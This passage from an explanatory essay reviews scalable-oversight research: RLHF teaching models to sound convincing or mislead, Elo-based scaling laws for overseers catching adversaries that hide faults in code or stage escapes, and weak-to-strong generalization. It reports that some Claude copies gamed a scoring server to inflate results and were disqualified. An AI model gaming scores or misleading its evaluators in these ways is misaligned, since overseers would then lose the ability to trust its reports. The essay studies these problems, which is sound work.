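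*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* described its training as standard RLHF, but its story experiments were not. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of texts that average around 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of these shortened training texts lacked enough information to answer the question. Because the model could rarely work out the right answer and could not earn a reward for being right, training could teach it little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

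They then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They counted this as a kind of success because the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. But the original study had reported roughly the same result, with reward rising while accuracy stayed flat. They did not ask people to judge any of these outputs, so it is unknown whether the new model's wrong answers had become more convincing.

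In a reply published with the criticism, the original researchers said they had withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable situation to imitate, and labelers at the upper levels of the book study were in a similar one, but it does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The story results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the facts, but they are poor evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is more reliable. About a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

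*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. On a product recommendation test, the model also made more unverified claims, used more vague wording and empty rhetoric, and more often misled with literally true statements.

None of this work trained a model on the judgments of people who had the kinds of help tested in 2022. Wen and colleagues pointed out that Saunders and colleagues had at least tried their critiques on subtle, misleading errors, unlike most later studies of assistance. Khan and colleagues came closer to training by selecting the most persuasive of several arguments. Elasky and colleagues measured how well debate labels solutions for use in training, but left the training for later. The 45% detection rate that assisted labelers achieved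 on planted flaws in 2022 therefore applies to flaws that people invented. A model trained against those labelers would have had many more attempts to find flaws they miss.

### A judge far less able than the model

The early experiments also tested only small differences in ability between the model and the people working with it. Labelers in the book and critique studies could do each task themselves, and on MMLU the chat assistant and the participants scored the same on their own. On QuALITY the assistant scored about 11 points higher, mainly because participants had only five minutes. Each experiment tested only one gap, so none could show how a method's benefit changes as the model's advantage grows.

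Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with games between models. An overseer tries to catch or resist an adversary, and each model receives an Elo rating, the measure used in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the adversary's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

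Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, a deficit of 200 points gives 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They proposed that skill at the game rises linearly with general ability between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, a model cannot play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above the upper one, it already plays as well as anyone can. The slope between the thresholds can differ for overseers and adversaries.

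The overseer's chance of winning depends heavily on the slopes. Suppose that an overseer and an adversary of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the adversary then gains 400 points of general ability. The overseer's chance falls to 9% if each of those points adds a full point to the adversary's rating in the game, but only to 36% if each adds a quarter of a point.

Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four games. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. The results were less favorable to oversight when one model hid a fault in a program and another inspected it, because the adversary's rating rose faster than the inspector's. More capable adversaries did better because they more often produced a fault that worked, though working faults were no harder to detect.

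A developer might also cross a large gap in several steps, having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This is close to the hope behind recursive reward modeling. All the steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, all slopes are 1, and the game favors overseers by 400 points when general ability is equal:

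| Steps | Effective rating difference per step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 against the overseer | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | None | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 in the overseer's favor | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 in the overseer's favor | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but they still fail two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, extra steps only lower the success rate. Crossing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two.

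Engels and colleagues estimated that, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for faults hidden in programs and 9.4% in a role-played escape. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. These are small games in which researchers told the adversary to misbehave and a model played the judge, so the percentages are weak evidence about how well people would supervise real work. The more useful lesson for the experiments of 2022 is that success at a single gap isn't enough to estimate either slope.

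Some evidence suggests that debate can help even when the judge is much weaker than the debater. On the logic puzzles used by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%, yet debate made the judge considerably more accurate. The gap between the two gpt-oss models on programming problems was much smaller, 67.7% against 59.0%, and debate did not help. The gap in solving ability therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether debate will help when the judge can check a specific objection. It may matter more when the judge cannot follow the question, as might happen in chemistry.

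### Learning from flawed labels

Another response to the gap is to accept that the judge's labels will contain mistakes and study what a stronger model learns from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance.

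Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, and its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor.

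Strong models almost always did better than their weaker supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two, and nearly 80% when the training also favored GPT-4's own confident predictions. In chess puzzles, the share recovered was above 40% for some small gaps but close to zero with the weakest supervisors. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) likewise found that the share fell steadily as the gap widened on an image-recognition test.

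The strong model did worst on the task closest to the early experiments, which was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, as a reward model does. It usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. When it was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it finished one pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly for models well beyond human ability.

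They also wrote that earlier experiments with human supervisors, including the book, critique and chat studies, had not addressed the main difficulties that such models may bring. The criticism fits the chat experiment as it was run, because its participants and the model tied on MMLU. It is a little harsh on the design, since Cotra meant sandwiching to imitate a supervisor who knows less than the model.

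Bowman and colleagues proposed training the assistant on the answers that participants reached with its help, but did not try it. Burns and colleagues' early weak-to-strong tests suggested that a strong model improves most on its supervisor when the supervisor's errors are hard for it to imitate. Many of the participants' confident mistakes probably came from the assistant itself, and those are likely to be among the easiest errors for it to learn. I therefore expect such training would produce less improvement than the weak-to-strong results on language tasks suggest.

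Burns and colleagues acknowledged limits to the comparison. Weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from people. The strong models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, which may have made their knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge that no person has written down.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the problem to test automated research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a model one-eighth its size. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, that would be an improvement from about 67% to 89% accuracy.

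One of the four earlier methods derives from the 2022 critique study. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, it used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. It recovered at most 0.23 of the gap on this task, although a supervisor with half a billion parameters may be too weak to use a good critique.

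The best new method also worked on mathematics (0.94) but less well on code (0.47). Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers adapted one of the leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough, and they tried only this one idea.

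The 0.97 also depended on having the correct labels. The copies of Claude could not see them, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored the predictions against them. Some copies used this access, or regularities in the data, to raise the score without learning anything from the weak supervisor, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Someone supervising a model on work that nobody can check would have no such server. The result shows that good methods exist for some pairs of models and can be found quickly with a reliable score, but not how to recognize a good method without one. Repeating the outer loop of a sandwiching experiment until the experts are satisfied has the same problem.

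### Tasks on which experts disagree

In nearly all the early experiments, each question had one accepted answer or was meant to have one. MMLU has an answer key, and QuALITY excludes questions without a majority answer. Summaries are harder to judge. Labelers who had read the same book disagreed about one time in five on which model-written summary was better, but the researchers treated this mostly as noise to average out. Saunders and colleagues dropped their comparison task, which had no objectively correct answers.

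In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the remaining cases are the important ones. They consider a plan in which AI systems do most of the research on whether the next, more capable system is safe. Somebody must turn that research into an overall estimate of the risk. This involves tasks that they call fuzzy and hard to supervise, because nobody has clear criteria for a good answer and people tend to misjudge the answers in consistent ways. A task without clear criteria can still be easy to supervise if people judge it reliably, as they do when they recognize a bus in a photograph, though few could define exactly what makes something look like one.

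The usual proposal is to split such a task into smaller parts. Suppose the question is whether a new model secretly pursues goals of its own, and one piece of evidence is an experiment on another model that researchers deliberately trained to do so. A reviewer can check whether the code ran as described and whether the numbers were copied correctly. She must also decide how far the result applies to the new model, which was trained differently. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question, and if she misjudges it, the overall estimate can be wrong even if every other part is sound.

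The proposals of 2018 assumed that one person could give a clear and correct verdict on each part. According to Bowkis and colleagues, when this fails, splitting the work still helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. Some disagreements probably meet this condition. For example, some of the safety researchers in *TASTE* disagreed only because one of them had misread a proposal, and a narrower question might have revealed this sooner. It would have helped less when they disagreed about what makes research valuable. Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often the condition holds for the work they have in mind and report no experiment on it.

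Putting the parts back together is a separate problem. One false step can settle a debate about a proof, so the judge need only check that step. But an estimate of risk rests on many uncertain findings that may share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all mislead if it were, the chance is at least 5%.

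The weighted vote in the chat experiment is a small example of this mistake. It was overconfident because answers produced with the same assistant were counted as independent. Researchers could find that error by checking the answer key, but a similar error about the safety of an untested model might go unnoticed until there was an accident.

A reviewer could reduce the problem by relying on a few decisive studies instead of hundreds, but if an AI system selects them, she has to trust its judgment about which ones matter. Splitting a task therefore helps most when the parts are easier to judge than the whole and someone can work out how their errors are related. In the tree of book summaries, most passage summaries were easier to judge than the summary of the whole book, but the labelers had no way to see when two chapter summaries shared a misunderstanding that came from the same model.

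Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test methods for such tasks. One is to use sandwiching again, with questions that experts in a field can judge well and outsiders cannot. This supplies a ground truth, but it limits the test to questions on which the experts are reliable, so it leaves out the disagreement that makes the real task hard. The other is to take research completed too recently for the model to have learned the outcome, and see whether people using the model reach the conclusions that held up. This avoids relying on experts' opinions in advance, at least for questions that later work has settled.
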